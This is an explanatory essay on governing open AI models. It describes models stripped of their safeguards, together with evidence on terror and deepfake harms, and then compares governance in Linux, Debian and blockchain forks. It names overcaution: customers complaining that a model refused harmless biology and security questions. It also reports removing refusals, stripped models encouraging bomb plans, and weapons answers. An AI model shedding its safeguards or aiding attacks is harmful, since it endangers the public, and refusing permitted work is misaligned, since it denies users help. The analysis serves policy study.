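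The count of deaths has the same problem. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 tools. The total covers all AI tools, so it doesn't establish how many of those people used a model with its safeguards removed, or would have failed without one. Marten's members would have the same difficulty estimating how many would-be attackers a filter stops, because they could look up how many altered copies exist but not how many attackers depend on them.

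The evidence is better for sexual images, partly because the harm needs fewer steps. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 celebrity models, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Most are small add-ons that teach an image generator one person's face, so strictly they add an ability rather than remove a refusal. But they still depend on open weights and on users being free to run a generator with its filter off. In a separate sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of 2,083 deepfake models depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

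Hawkins and colleagues could not count the images that people made with these models, because that happens on private computers. They also avoided generating any themselves, for ethical reasons, and inferred the models' purpose from names, tags and descriptions. Civitai bans sexual images of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to be vague, so these labels probably understate how many models people made for pornography. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, got nearer to use by studying more than 40 million images on Civitai as well as 230,000 models. They describe a disproportionate rise in sexual content and in deepfakes, particularly of women. (Civitai has since promised to remove every model in the Hawkins count, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*.)

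The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images online, starts with the images rather than the models. Casper and colleagues cite its 2024 findings, along with other research, to conclude that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. This does not establish how much of the material exists or how much offenders would have made by other means. But it concerns tools that offenders have used, which the download figures cannot show, and making the images is harmful even if the offender does nothing further.

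### The case for removing safeguards, and the replies

Many people who make or use altered models are tired of pointless refusals. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, customers complained that it refused to answer harmless questions about biology and computer security. Wright agrees that excessive refusals are a problem but thinks that removing safeguards altogether in response is reckless, "to say the least".

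Part of the difficulty is that models often have little information about users beyond what users say about themselves. In the Tech Against Terrorism tests, models answered the same technical request 17% of the time when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. A stricter model would help fewer liars but also turn away more real researchers. A company with a hosted service can try to tell them apart by checking who its customers are, but an open-source licence cannot require such checks.

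Security testers argue that they need to know what an attacker's model can do, and that a model that refuses to write an attack cannot help them rehearse one. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, said that police might use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack.

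Testing is a good reason to make a stripped copy, but a weaker reason to publish one. A security firm can alter a model and keep it on its own machines. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving the result to everyone. The testers' best answer is that small firms and independent researchers may lack the skill or computers to remove safeguards, so a rule against publishing would favour large companies. How much that matters depends on how hard removal is, and removal has become so easy that its difficulty is now a weak argument for either side. If almost anyone can strip a model, small firms don't need published copies, but banning those copies wouldn't stop many criminals.

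Researchers have also learned from altering models. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues published work on how refusals operate inside a model, and later software for removing refusals built on it. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about where that work has led.

Others object to a few companies deciding what everyone's AI may discuss. The developer of one popular removal program told NPR that a "very small set of entities" was setting the limits, which he found intellectually stifling. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will use them to stay in power. R1 1776 is the best example for his side, because the limits that Perplexity removed protected a government from criticism. But the argument justifies removing far fewer limits than its supporters claim. Someone can reject political censorship and still want a model to refuse to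 help with a bomb, and Abliteration's remaining refusals suggest that even a company selling unrestricted AI accepts some limits.

Critics also doubt that the trade is mainly about freedom. The Strategist, a commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes online services that advertise low refusal rates, keep no record of what users ask and take payment in cryptocurrency. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor quoted by Wright, expects a "grey market" of companies selling stripped versions of other developers' models. Hunter worries more about the models' tone than the information they give. He has seen some stripped models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further.

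Tech Against Terrorism compared answers from 27 models with the results of equivalent web searches. By its own grading, 15 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. Defenders of stripped models often argue that the same information is on the internet anyway, and these results contradict that for some requests. But only two of the 27 models had lost their safeguards, so at least 13 of the 15 gave such an answer with their safeguards still in place.

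## How Linux and Debian enforce rules on the official version

Anyone can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result without permission, but changing a project's official version requires it. Linux and Debian have each spent more than thirty years working out who can give that permission. Strictly speaking, Linux is a kernel, the core program of an operating system, which manages the computer's memory, processor and devices. Debian is a distribution, which combines the kernel with tens of thousands of other programs into a complete, installable system. One man has the final say on what enters the kernel, while Debian's members can vote on its most disputed questions.

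### How a change gets into Linux

A contributor writes a patch, a file that lists lines to add and delete, and emails it to the mailing list for the relevant part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management. Developers on the list criticise the patch, and the contributor revises and resends it. The subsystem maintainer, the developer in charge of that part, must then approve the patch. Maintainers add the patches they accept to their own copies of the kernel's source. Every day a shared repository, linux-next, combines these copies, which exposes conflicting patches.

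Every two or three months, Linux has a merge window that lasts about two weeks. The top maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, to pull their patches into his repository, the mainline, and he agrees or refuses. According to *How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, a minor fix can be accepted quickly, but a large and controversial change may take years.

Torvalds does not have time to inspect everything he merges. He personally chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, released in 2011. The merge window of December 2025 brought in 12,314 changes, according to *Leading items* from LWN, a news site that follows kernel development. Torvalds relies on the judgement of the top maintainers, and they rely on the maintainers of smaller areas who send them patches, in what kernel developers call a chain of trust.

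Torvalds's repository, called the mainline, is the official version of the Linux kernel because other people build on it, not because it differs technically from other copies. The team that issues fixes for released kernels takes a patch only if the mainline already has it, and distributions such as Debian build their own kernels from those releases. Getting code into the mainline also saves its author work. When someone changes an internal function, other developers update any merged code that relies on it, but developers who keep their code outside the mainline have to update it themselves for each new release.

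### Refusing to merge

Neither Torvalds nor a maintainer can order a volunteer to write anything, but they can refuse what the volunteer submits. In August 2025 Torvalds rejected a set of changes for RISC-V processors because it arrived the day before the merge window closed and added what he considered garbage to files that the whole kernel shares. He told the maintainer to try again early in the next window. The maintainer apologised and promised to stop being late. The delay was enough of a penalty because the maintainer wanted his work in the kernel.

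A maintainer can block changes only in his own area. In early 2025 the developer in charge of DMA, the code that lets devices read and write memory directly, objected to code that would let drivers written in the Rust programming language use it. Torvalds replied in the mailing-list thread *Rust kernel policy* (2025) that maintainers were free to ignore Rust, but that if they did, "you get no say on the Rust code". Krummrich (2025), a developer who works on Rust drivers, quotes a blunter passage in which Torvalds tells maintainers they are wrong if they think they control who or what can use their code. Torvalds was referring to other parts of the kernel, but maintainers have even less control over the public's use of their code because of the open licence.

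Torvalds can also remove code that he merged earlier. Bcachefs is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that organises data on a disk. After more than a year of arguments over it, Torvalds changed its status to "externally maintained" in August 2025. Corbet (2025), in *Bcachefs goes to "externally maintained"*, took this to mean that further changes were unlikely to get in soon. Torvalds then deleted bcachefs from version 6.18. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 6.18 to Ship Without Bcachefs* reports that development continues outside the kernel, as a module that users install separately. The project lost its place in the official version and the free repairs that came with it, but anyone could still run it.

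Shutting out a contributor also hurts the kernel, because the project loses that person's good patches. At the December 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of invited senior developers, Torvalds asked for linux-next to drop any maintainer's repository that broke it until the maintainer fixed the fault. Ted Ts'o, who works on filesystems, pointed out that nobody would then be testing the dropped code alongside everything else.

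### If Torvalds stops

The kernel's documentation still says that only one person, Linus Torvalds, can merge patches into the mainline. LWN reports that in practice several people have access to his repository, and that others did the merging for a release in 2018. Until 2026, though, the project had no written procedure for replacing him.

Dan Williams, a kernel developer at Intel, drafted a succession plan after the summit and posted it on 23 January, describing it as "a plan for a plan" (Williams, 2026). It applies if the people who maintain the mainline become unable or unwilling to continue and have not arranged a handover. It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?* calls it the first formal succession process in the project's history and notes that Torvalds signed the change that added it to the kernel's documentation.

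*Linux kernel project continuity*, part of the kernel's documentation, sets out the steps. Within 72 hours, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit opens a discussion with its invitees. If the organiser cannot, the chair of the Technical Advisory Board does. The board is a group of developers that advises the Linux Foundation, the non-profit with which Torvalds has his contract. The invitees and the board then meet as soon as possible, online or in person, and may bring in other maintainers. If the last summit was more than 15 months ago, the board decides whom to invite. Within two weeks, a representative of the group must tell the wider community what will happen next, and the Linux Foundation supports the outcome.

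The procedure does not specify who declares that the mainline has lost its maintainers, which is presumably when the 72 hours would start, or how the meeting reaches a decision if its members disagree. They could choose another single leader or give the job to a group. Williams named the file "conclave", after the assembly of cardinals that elects a pope. The comparison is fairly accurate, since the plan mostly consists of putting trusted people together and expecting them to agree.

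The plan also depends on everyone else accepting the result. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who administers the kernel.org servers, told the summit that developers have local copies of everything they need and could keep working if an attack took the site offline. Those copies would also let a disappointed faction carry on under its own leader. The meeting can decide which repository gets the Linux Foundation's support, and most distributions would probably follow that decision, but the plan cannot require them to.

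### The maintainers who lost their roles in 2024

On 18 October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel's second most senior developer, sent a patch that deleted about a dozen people from MAINTAINERS, the file that lists who is responsible for each part of the kernel. Most had Russian email addresses. He gave only "various compliance requirements" as the reason and said the entries could come back if "sufficient documentation" was provided. Another maintainer, Uytterhoeven (2024), noted that the deletion was already part of a test release by 21 October.

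The project gave its reason six days after the patch, in reply to a farewell message on the mailing list from Serge Semin, one of the people it had removed. Bottomley (2024), a long-standing kernel developer, apologised for how the project had handled the matter and summarised its legal advice. Under that advice, nobody could be in the MAINTAINERS file if their employer, or a company that owned their employer, was under sanctions from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. He explained that the project could not ignore American law because the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States. The missing documentation was proof that a person did not work for such a company, and Linux Foundation lawyers would check it.

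The developers lost only their roles as maintainers. heise online's *Several Russian maintainers kicked out*, which counts twelve people, reports that the drivers they had looked after stayed in the kernel. Bottomley hoped that the project would not have to remove any of their existing patches, and offered Semin an entry in the kernel's credits. The licence had not changed, so all of them could still download, alter and republish the whole kernel. At least one, Abylay Ospan, got his role back within weeks, and a reader's comment on LWN (2024) links to the change that reinstated him.

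The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (January 2025) explains what developers may do under American sanctions. The sanctions usually exempt "informational materials", and published source code appears to count. Under this guidance, a developer may therefore accept an unsolicited patch from an employee of a sanctioned company, improve it and merge it, unless it directly benefits that company's products. Discussing improvements with the employee is riskier, because that might amount to providing a service. This is close to Fontana's distinction between modifying code and taking part in a project.

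Even this rule is hard to enforce against a determined contributor. Heise online observed that removed developers could write from another address, which would make it difficult to establish where a patch really came from. The Linux Foundation's guidance describes this tactic as common and warns that disguising a contributor does not change the legal position.

The Record's *Russia says it might build its own Linux community* puts the number removed at eleven. It reports that Russia's digital ministry called the removals discriminatory and promised to build an "alternative structure". Ivan Panchenko, co-founder of a Russian database company, thought that Russian developers might create their own forks of the kernel. He also thought that the removals would not do the kernel much damage, because Russian developers contributed too little to it. Torvalds ruled out reversing the removals.

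Kernel developers had no vote on any of this. When someone worried that the project could abuse vague "compliance" grounds, Bottomley agreed that the project should have been more open, but replied that hardly anyone except Kroah-Hartman could get a maintainer removed that way. Restricting the power to so few people does little to limit how they use it. An AI project that adopted the kernel's structure for safety would have the same weakness, because the power to remove careless maintainers at short notice could also be used against inconvenient ones.

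### Who may vote in Debian

Only Debian's members, called developers, can vote, and the project vets them carefully. Applicants normally contribute for some time before finding an existing developer to recommend them. Developers confirm an applicant's identity, often in person, by signing the applicant's cryptographic key, a file that works as an unforgeable signature. An application manager questions applicants about free-software principles and Debian's procedures and reviews their work, and the project's account managers make the final decision. Getting a second vote under a false name is a serious problem for projects that let anybody vote, and these checks make it laborious.

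The key also protects the official version. Debian's archive, the collection of packages from which users install and update their systems, rejects any upload that isn't signed by someone authorized to make it. A member who loses that authorization can still publish packages on a personal website, but Debian's users will not receive them as updates.

Any developer can propose a general resolution, which is a formal decision by the whole membership. It needs K other developers to second it, where n is the number of developers and

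Q = √n / 2, and K is 5 or Q, whichever is smaller.

Debian had 1,045 developers in August 2026, which made Q about 16.2, so a proposal needed five developers to second it. Opponents can write a rival text, find their own five supporters and put it on the same ballot instead of campaigning for a simple no. Developers often second contradictory texts because they think voters should have the choice. In 2026, for example, Russ Allbery seconded two options that allowed AI-written contributions and one that prohibited them.

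### How Debian counts the votes

Voters rank the options, and "none of the above" is always one of them. For any two options A and B, let V(A,B) be the number of ballots that rank A above B, and let D stand for "none of the above". An option stays in the contest only if it passes two tests:

V(A,D) ≥ 3Q, and V(A,D) > N × V(D,A).

The first test is the quorum, which prevents a handful of people from deciding for everyone while the rest are busy. In August 2026 it was 3 × √1045 / 2, or about 48.5, so an option needed at least 49 voters who preferred it to "none of the above". The second test is the majority. For most decisions, more voters must prefer the option to "none of the above" than the reverse. The ratio must exceed three to one for a change to a founding document, such as the Social Contract, which sets out Debian's promises to users and the free-software community.

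Debian then uses the Condorcet method, which compares the surviving options in pairs and picks the one that beats each of the others. Sometimes no option does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under Debian's constitution, the narrowest defeats are then discarded until an option is unbeaten.

Debian's ranked ballots let voters record opinions that a vote for a single option could not. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) explained how he had voted in August. He put two options that allowed AI-assisted work under conditions at the top, then two that discouraged it, then "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which he thought ignored people's concerns. Below that he put "none of the above", and last the three options that would forbid AI use in various ways. His ballot therefore counted against "Responsible Use" in its comparisons with the four options he preferred,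 but for it in the comparison with "none of the above".

### The August 2026 vote on language models

The vote decided whether members may use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, in their work for Debian. It ran from 15 to 28 August, after three weeks of discussion, and Debian (2026) tallied 425 votes, from about 41% of members. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the full text of all eight options. In the table, each result lists the votes for that row's option first.

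| Option | Rule on AI-assisted work | Against "none of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use of Generative AI | Allowed, disclosure encouraged | 281–126 | Winner |
| A cautious approach to generative AI | Allowed but discouraged | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions | Allowed, with disclosure of significant use | 267–139 | 148–203 |
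| Accept AI contributions for Debian specific work | Allowed, with a label | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Avoid the use of LLM (on climate grounds) | Discouraged, not banned | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| Debian is created by humans | AI output banned, AI as a research aid allowed | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical | AI-written messages banned, other use discouraged | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| No LLM contributions, via the Social Contract | Banned | 144–257 | 115–287 |

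All eight options easily reached the quorum. The outright ban would have changed the Social Contract, so it needed more than three votes in favour for every vote against. With 257 against, that meant more than 771 in favour, nearly twice the number of people who voted. The ban also fell well short of a simple majority, so it would have failed even without the higher threshold.

"Responsible Use" beat every rival. The closest, "Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions", lost by 203 votes to 148, with the remaining 74 voters ranking the two equally. Under the winning text, Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI. Contributors have to understand, review and test what they submit, and remain responsible for it. They should not give confidential material to outside AI services without authorisation, and should discuss large automated changes with the project beforehand.

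The proposal "Debian is created by humans" would have barred AI output from members' direct contributions, and voters preferred it to "none of the above" by 213 to 192. If it had been the only proposal and people had voted the same way, Debian would now prohibit AI output that it allows. Because the ballot included other options, voters could show that most of them preferred a permissive rule. A project that holds a yes-or-no vote on a safety measure could therefore adopt one version when most of its members would have preferred another.

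### What the ballot admitted about enforcement

Debian can check a package for forbidden files, but it cannot observe how members write their contributions. In a section on possible issues, the ban's supporters wrote, "While enforcement could be a challenge, this is a statement of intent". They trusted the community to follow it in good faith. The text on Debian-specific work called a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable", and the climate text acknowledged that LLM use "can be hard if not impossible to detect".

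Only "Reject LLMs as far as practical" specified penalties. It would have treated undisclosed AI use, or sending other members an AI-written message, as a breach of Debian's code of conduct, subject to disciplinary action. These requirements applied to work and discussions inside Debian. The proposal also asked everyone outside the project to stop using LLMs, but only as a request, and it acknowledged that many would ignore it.

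The other gap concerned upstream projects. Debian's members mostly package software that others have written. The outright ban did not cover upstream projects, though it allowed for including them later. "Reject LLMs" explained that many upstream developers disagreed, so "a complete ban on LLM output as part of Debian is currently impractical". The climate text admitted that Debian "cannot really impose LLM policies on other projects".

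The ban would have produced odd results. A member could not have used a language model to package a program, but could have used one to write the program, published it as an upstream project, and then packaged it by hand. Debian would also have kept distributing the Linux kernel, which accepts AI-assisted patches as long as contributors label them. GCC, the compiler that turns much of Debian's source code into working programs, refuses AI-generated code, according to It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*. Each project's rule covers its own repository, and a Debian system includes software from all of them.

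Kernel developers have the same trouble with disclosure. At the December 2025 summit, Sasha Levin said he would update the documentation to ask that AI tools label the patches they help with, but that he would not try to enforce this. Ts'o pointed out that some people may want to lie. Levin thought the tools had one advantage over human contributors because they follow such instructions when they find them in the documentation.

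Debian had nearly voted on AI models themselves a year earlier. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) contains a proposal by Mo Zhou to declare that models published under a free licence without their training data or training program do not meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines. This would have kept them out of "main", the section of the archive that makes up the official distribution. The proposal was stricter than the Open Source Initiative's AI definition, which does not always require the data itself. Eight developers seconded it, but Zhou withdrew it before a vote.

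In a comment on LWN, geofft (2025) noted that one Debian developer read the text as requiring the training data itself to be in main, and asked what that would mean for extremely large datasets. Nobody could have evaded this rule by working in private, since anyone could have seen whether a model came with its data. But the rule would have governed only what Debian distributes, so users could still have downloaded an excluded model from its makers and run it on a Debian machine.

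### Those who lose a vote and leave

The decision binds only the people who stay in Debian, and it partly determines how many stay. Antoine Le Gonidec had seconded four of the eight options in 2026, all four hostile to language models. He resigned after the result, writing that he was "no longer willing to be seen as a part of Debian". Hertzog had expected departures whichever side won, because some members would have stopped contributing under a ban.

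In 2014 a group of dissenters forked Debian over systemd, the program that starts first on many Linux systems and then starts the others. Debian's technical committee had chosen it as the default that February, on its chairman's casting vote. Critics thought systemd made too many assumptions about the rest of the system and restricted users' choices. In November Debian's members voted on proposals to guarantee support for alternatives, and the winning option was that no general resolution was needed.

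A group calling itself the Veteran Unix Admins then announced Devuan, a fork of Debian without systemd, to support users and distributors who preferred the older startup software. Linux Magazine's *Debian Gets Forked* quotes the founders' complaint about "the take-over of Debian by the Gnome project", which develops a popular Linux desktop.

Devuan survived, but it took two and a half years to produce its first stable version. That version came out in May 2017, about two years after the Debian release it was based on. Later versions arrived faster, and in 2023 Devuan was only about two months behind Debian. It keeps up by taking most of its packages from Debian unchanged and replacing those that depend on systemd, so it still relies on Debian's work. The split did not change Debian's default startup software. When Debian's members voted on the issue again in 2019, they kept systemd and expressed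 support for exploring alternatives.

Debian's choice also affected people who had no vote in it. Ubuntu, a distribution that takes most of its code from Debian, had developed its own startup program, Upstart, but switched to systemd after Debian did. Debian had no authority over Ubuntu, but following Debian took less work than supporting a different startup program across many packages.

Devuan's founders needed years to remove systemd from their copy of Debian because many of Debian's programs had come to depend on it. Nothing else in Marten depends on its filter, so a user can remove it in an hour. Copies tend to keep an upstream decision when undoing it takes a lot of work, so developers who want a safeguard to spread this way would have to make the rest of the system depend on it.

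### What an AI project can borrow

Marten could copy most of these methods. If its members vote that every release must have the filter on, its maintainers can refuse any patch that weakens the filter. A company that builds its product on Marten has a good reason to accept their decisions, because its engineers would otherwise have to reapply any rejected change to every new release. Marten's members should also vote on rules they can check. Anyone can download a release and see whether the filter is on, but a rule that maintainers must not use stripped models at home would depend on trust, as Debian's ban would have.

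The threat of refusing contributions is much weaker for model weights. Unlike kernel code outside the mainline, a fine-tuned model keeps working without help from the original developers, and its maker usually has nothing to submit to them. For example, Eric Hartford did not need Meta to merge his uncensored models into LLaMA.

Linux and Debian have never tried to govern what people do with their software. The Open Source Definition even took its clause against restricting fields of use from the Debian Free Software Guidelines. This restraint does the two projects little harm, because most of their rules protect the quality of the software. Someone who ignores those rules on his own machine mainly harms himself, for example by crashing his computer with a badly patched private kernel. But a user who deletes Marten's filter to write malicious software harms other people, and the maintainers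 can't stop him by refusing his patches, because he never has to send them any.

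## How blockchains decide, and what happens to those who refuse

A person who runs a private kernel can ignore Torvalds and still have a working computer, but ignoring a blockchain's rules may leave them with money that nobody accepts. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that thousands of computers store and check independently, and no company keeps the master copy. The software is open source and the ledger is public, so anyone can copy both, but the copy is usually worth much less than the original.

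### How a rule changes

A node is a computer that stores and checks the ledger. On Bitcoin, some node operators are also miners, who compete to add the next block (a batch of transactions) and earn new coins when they succeed. Every node tests each block against the rules in its own software and rejects any block that breaks them.

To change a rule, developers publish a new version of the software, and each node operator decides whether to install it. If nearly everyone does, the ledger continues under the new rule. If some nodes accept a block that others reject, each group keeps adding blocks that the other will not recognise. This chain split leaves two ledgers with the same history before that block. Anyone who had ten coins before the split has ten on each chain afterwards.

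Developers can tighten a rule (a "soft fork") without every operator updating, as long as most miners enforce the stricter rule, because older nodes still accept blocks that obey it. When developers loosen a rule (a "hard fork"), older nodes reject the new blocks, so operators who don't update are left on a separate chain.

Developers therefore try to measure support first, often by asking miners to put a marker in their blocks. A recent proposal, BIP-110, would have limited the images and other non-financial data stored in Bitcoin transactions. The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026) explains that the proposal needed markers in 1,109 of the 2,016 blocks (55%) in a period of about two weeks. Only 51 blocks had one. On 8 August 2026 the proposal's supporters went ahead anyway, and their nodes began rejecting every block without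 the marker.

Their chain produced two blocks and stopped. The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* reports that two days later, 3,125 of the 27,046 nodes in one survey were still at its last block. That is nearly 12%, far above the proposal's share of the mining. Those nodes were enforcing the rules their owners had chosen, but no new transactions reached them.

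Bitcoin makes decisions off-chain, where people argue, signal and then choose whether to install the software. Other blockchains hold votes on the ledger itself. Token holders vote by sending transactions, a program counts the tokens behind each choice, and the result takes effect without anyone installing anything. EOSIO uses such votes to elect its block producers, who do the job that miners do on Bitcoin. *Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (2022) found that only 84,668 of the 1,739,839 accounts entitled to vote on EOSIO, or 4.87%, had ever voted, and nearly half of those had voted through a proxy.

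When a vote's result takes effect automatically, no maintainer can ignore it, which appeals to people who distrust leaders. But it also means thousands of operators can no longer reject a bad decision by not updating their software. They can still refuse, but only by copying the ledger and starting their own chain.

### The DAO and Ethereum Classic

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments in its currency, ether (ETH), and runs programs called smart contracts. The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. It opened on 30 April 2016 and raised about $150 million by selling tokens to people who expected to vote on what it funded.

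In mid-June an attacker took about 3.6 million ETH (some $50 million) from it. *From Technology to Society* (2020) traces the theft to a feature designed to protect dissenters, which let investors who disagreed with the majority split off with their share of the money. The attacker could call the payout function again before the program had finished recording the first payout, and so collected the same share many times.

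On 16 June, the day before the theft, ether was priced at $20.59 and The DAO's tokens were worth $221 million in total, according to CoinMarketCap's *Historical Snapshot* (2016). Ether soon fell below $13. But The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether locked up for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue about whether to take it back.

The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that funded much of the development, declined to decide whether to reverse the theft. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make the choice. A coin vote, with one vote per unit of ether, would instead set the default in Geth, a widely used program for running a node. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) reports that over 85% of votes favored reversing the theft. Turnout was under 6% of all ether, so the holders of about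 5% of ether chose the default for most operators.

The change took effect at block 1,920,000, on 20 July 2016. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) explains that it was an "irregular state change", a one-off exception in the software that left Ethereum's general rules alone. It moved all the ether in a list of accounts to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ETH. The transfer came to about 12 million ETH, much more than the attacker had taken, because volunteers had used the same flaw to get the remaining money out first.

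On the day of the fork, Ethereum's main founder, Buterin (2016), reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners had followed the new version. He also told people who refused the fork how to stay on the old chain, by starting the updated program with a setting that opposed it. He warned them about replay attacks, in which somebody copies a payment from one chain and repeats it on the other. This was possible because both chains accepted the same signatures.

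Those who refused the change continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic (ETC), on which the theft still stands. Although theirs was the original record, the altered chain became the official version and kept the name Ethereum, the foundation, and most of the developers and users.

On 18 August, four weeks after the split, all ETC was worth $140 million and all ETH $894 million, according to CoinMarketCap's snapshot for that day. The old chain was therefore worth about 16% as much as the new one. That ratio had fallen to 7% by July 2017, according to figures in CoinMarketCap's *Historical Snapshot* (2017), and was below 1% when ether reached a record price in August 2025.

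Ethereum Classic has nonetheless survived for ten years. In August 2026 CoinMarketCap's *Ethereum Classic* listed it at $6.61 a coin, about four times its price in August 2016, with a total value of $1.04 billion. The page also describes several "51% attacks", the last in August 2020, in which someone who controls most of the mining power rewrites recent blocks and spends the same coins twice. A small chain is easier to attack because an attacker needs less mining power to gain a majority. CoinMarketCap attributes Ethereum's greater popularity to its larger numbers of users and developers, which attract more of both.

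### Bitcoin Cash and the abandoned SegWit2x

Bitcoin's software originally limited each block to 1 MB of data. As more people used Bitcoin, they had to bid against one another for space, and fees rose. One camp wanted bigger blocks. Its opponents thought bigger blocks would be harder to process and would concentrate mining in fewer hands. They preferred SegWit, a change that made room for more transactions by moving signatures out of the space the limit covered.

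In May 2017 a group of companies and miners tried to settle the matter with the New York Agreement. *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development* (2021) describes their plan, SegWit2x, as adopting SegWit first and raising the limit to 2 MB by November. Meanwhile some users announced that from 1 August their nodes would reject any block that did not signal support for SegWit. BIP-110's supporters used the same tactic nine years later, but in 2017 most miners acted before the deadline. *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (2023) dates their decision to 20 July, when SegWit2x's backers passed an 80% threshold for enforcing the signal. The users' threat may have hurried them, though many had already promised to adopt SegWit.

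The strongest supporters of big blocks launched Bitcoin Cash on 1 August rather than wait for November. It copied the whole ledger and raised the block size limit to 8 MB. They made its rules incompatible with Bitcoin's so that the two chains could not merge again. Bitmain, a large maker of mining equipment, backed them. Everyone who owned bitcoin received one coin on the new chain for each bitcoin they held.

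SegWit2x failed more quietly when its organisers cancelled the increase to 2 MB in November. *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019) attributes the cancellation to a lack of majority consensus. The plan's backers had controlled over 80% of the mining in July, so they could have produced the larger blocks. But miners have to cover their costs, and the coins they earned would have been worth little if exchanges and users had kept treating the 1 MB chain as Bitcoin.

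A Bitcoin Cash coin sold for very roughly a tenth of the price of a bitcoin in its first days, and for less than a hundredth by 2025. The Bitcoin Cash network has room for far more payments than Bitcoin but carries far fewer, so the extra capacity its founders left Bitcoin to get has mostly gone unused.

### Steem and Hive

Steem is a blockchain for social media, and its best-known website is Steemit, where users earn tokens for popular posts. Token holders elect 20 "witnesses", who produce the blocks and decide which version of the software the network runs. A holder's vote counts in proportion to their tokens, and they can give its full weight to each of up to 30 candidates. A bloc that outvotes all others can therefore fill all 20 seats.

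Researchers had seen the danger in this. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* attributed 892,426 blocks to the token holders who had elected the blocks' producers, and found that a few large holders accounted for most of the blocks. The paper appeared in February 2020, the same month the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit's parent company and the tokens it owned.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that govern themselves by smart contract, puts Sun's purchase at 30% of all STEEM tokens. The witnesses installed software that froze those tokens. On 2 March three large exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted for Sun's candidates with tokens their customers had deposited, and his side took the top 20 places. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after customers protested, but Sun kept control in the end.

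The customers had not authorised any of this. An exchange holds its customers' tokens in its own accounts, so the ledger shows it as their owner and lets it vote. To vote on Steem it also had to lock the tokens up for weeks, which left customers worried about withdrawing their own money. (Voting by token is open to purchase even without an exchange's help, a weakness that other voting rules try to remedy.)

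On 20 March many of Steem's developers, witnesses and writers started Hive. They copied the ledger, with its posts and balances, and gave holders one HIVE for each STEEM, except for the tokens Sun had bought and some accounts that had backed his witnesses. The founders could leave out Sun's stake because they set the new ledger's opening balances themselves, whereas freezing it on Steem had only started a fight.

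Sun's side could also change account balances. In May 2020, Steem's new witnesses seized tokens worth several million dollars from dozens of accounts, many belonging to people who had moved to Hive.

This is the only one of the three cases in which the chain started by the people who left soon became the more valuable one. HIVE was selling for well above STEEM by late April 2020 and was still worth more in 2025, when both were worth much less than a dollar. Sun had bought the tokens and the company, but most of the people who made the ledger worth using could leave. The card game Splinterlands, one of Steem's most popular applications, moved to Hive within months.

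### Why leaving costs more on a ledger

When Bitcoin developers proposed in August 2026 to mark BIP-110 as closed, one node operator objected that he was still running his node and accepting payments on its chain. Murch (2026), in *BIP 110*, replied that he was free to stay there but that the chain was now a "forkcoin", a separate currency that did not belong on Bitcoin's list of proposals. The operator's software still worked, but he lacked other people to pay him.

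*Challenging Practical Features of Bitcoin by the Main Altcoins* (2021) equates the strength of a currency with the number of people who use it. The effect on someone deciding whether to leave can be put as an inequality. Suppose a ledger has N users, and each of them values every other user on the same chain at c dollars a month. If n users leave, each of them gains g dollars a month from rules they like better. Someone in that group receives cn + g after leaving, and would have had about c(N − n) by staying behind. Leaving therefore pays if

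cn + g > c(N − n), or n > N/2 − g/(2c).

If a chain with 10,000 users is worth one cent to each person per user on it, and leaving brings each person a gain of $5, then leaving is worthwhile only when more than 4,750 people go together. Anyone who moves first loses money unless thousands follow, so even people who dislike a decision tend to wait. If c is zero, as it is for a private copy of a program, leaving is worthwhile even for one person acting alone, however small the gain.

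Some real users have more influence than others. An exchange that lists a coin makes it easy for every holder to sell, so a few exchanges and wallet makers can sway the outcome, as SegWit2x's organisers found. Some assets also force a choice between chains. If a company keeps one dollar in the bank for each token it issues, a split doubles the tokens but not the dollars, so the tokens keep their value only on the chain the company recognises.

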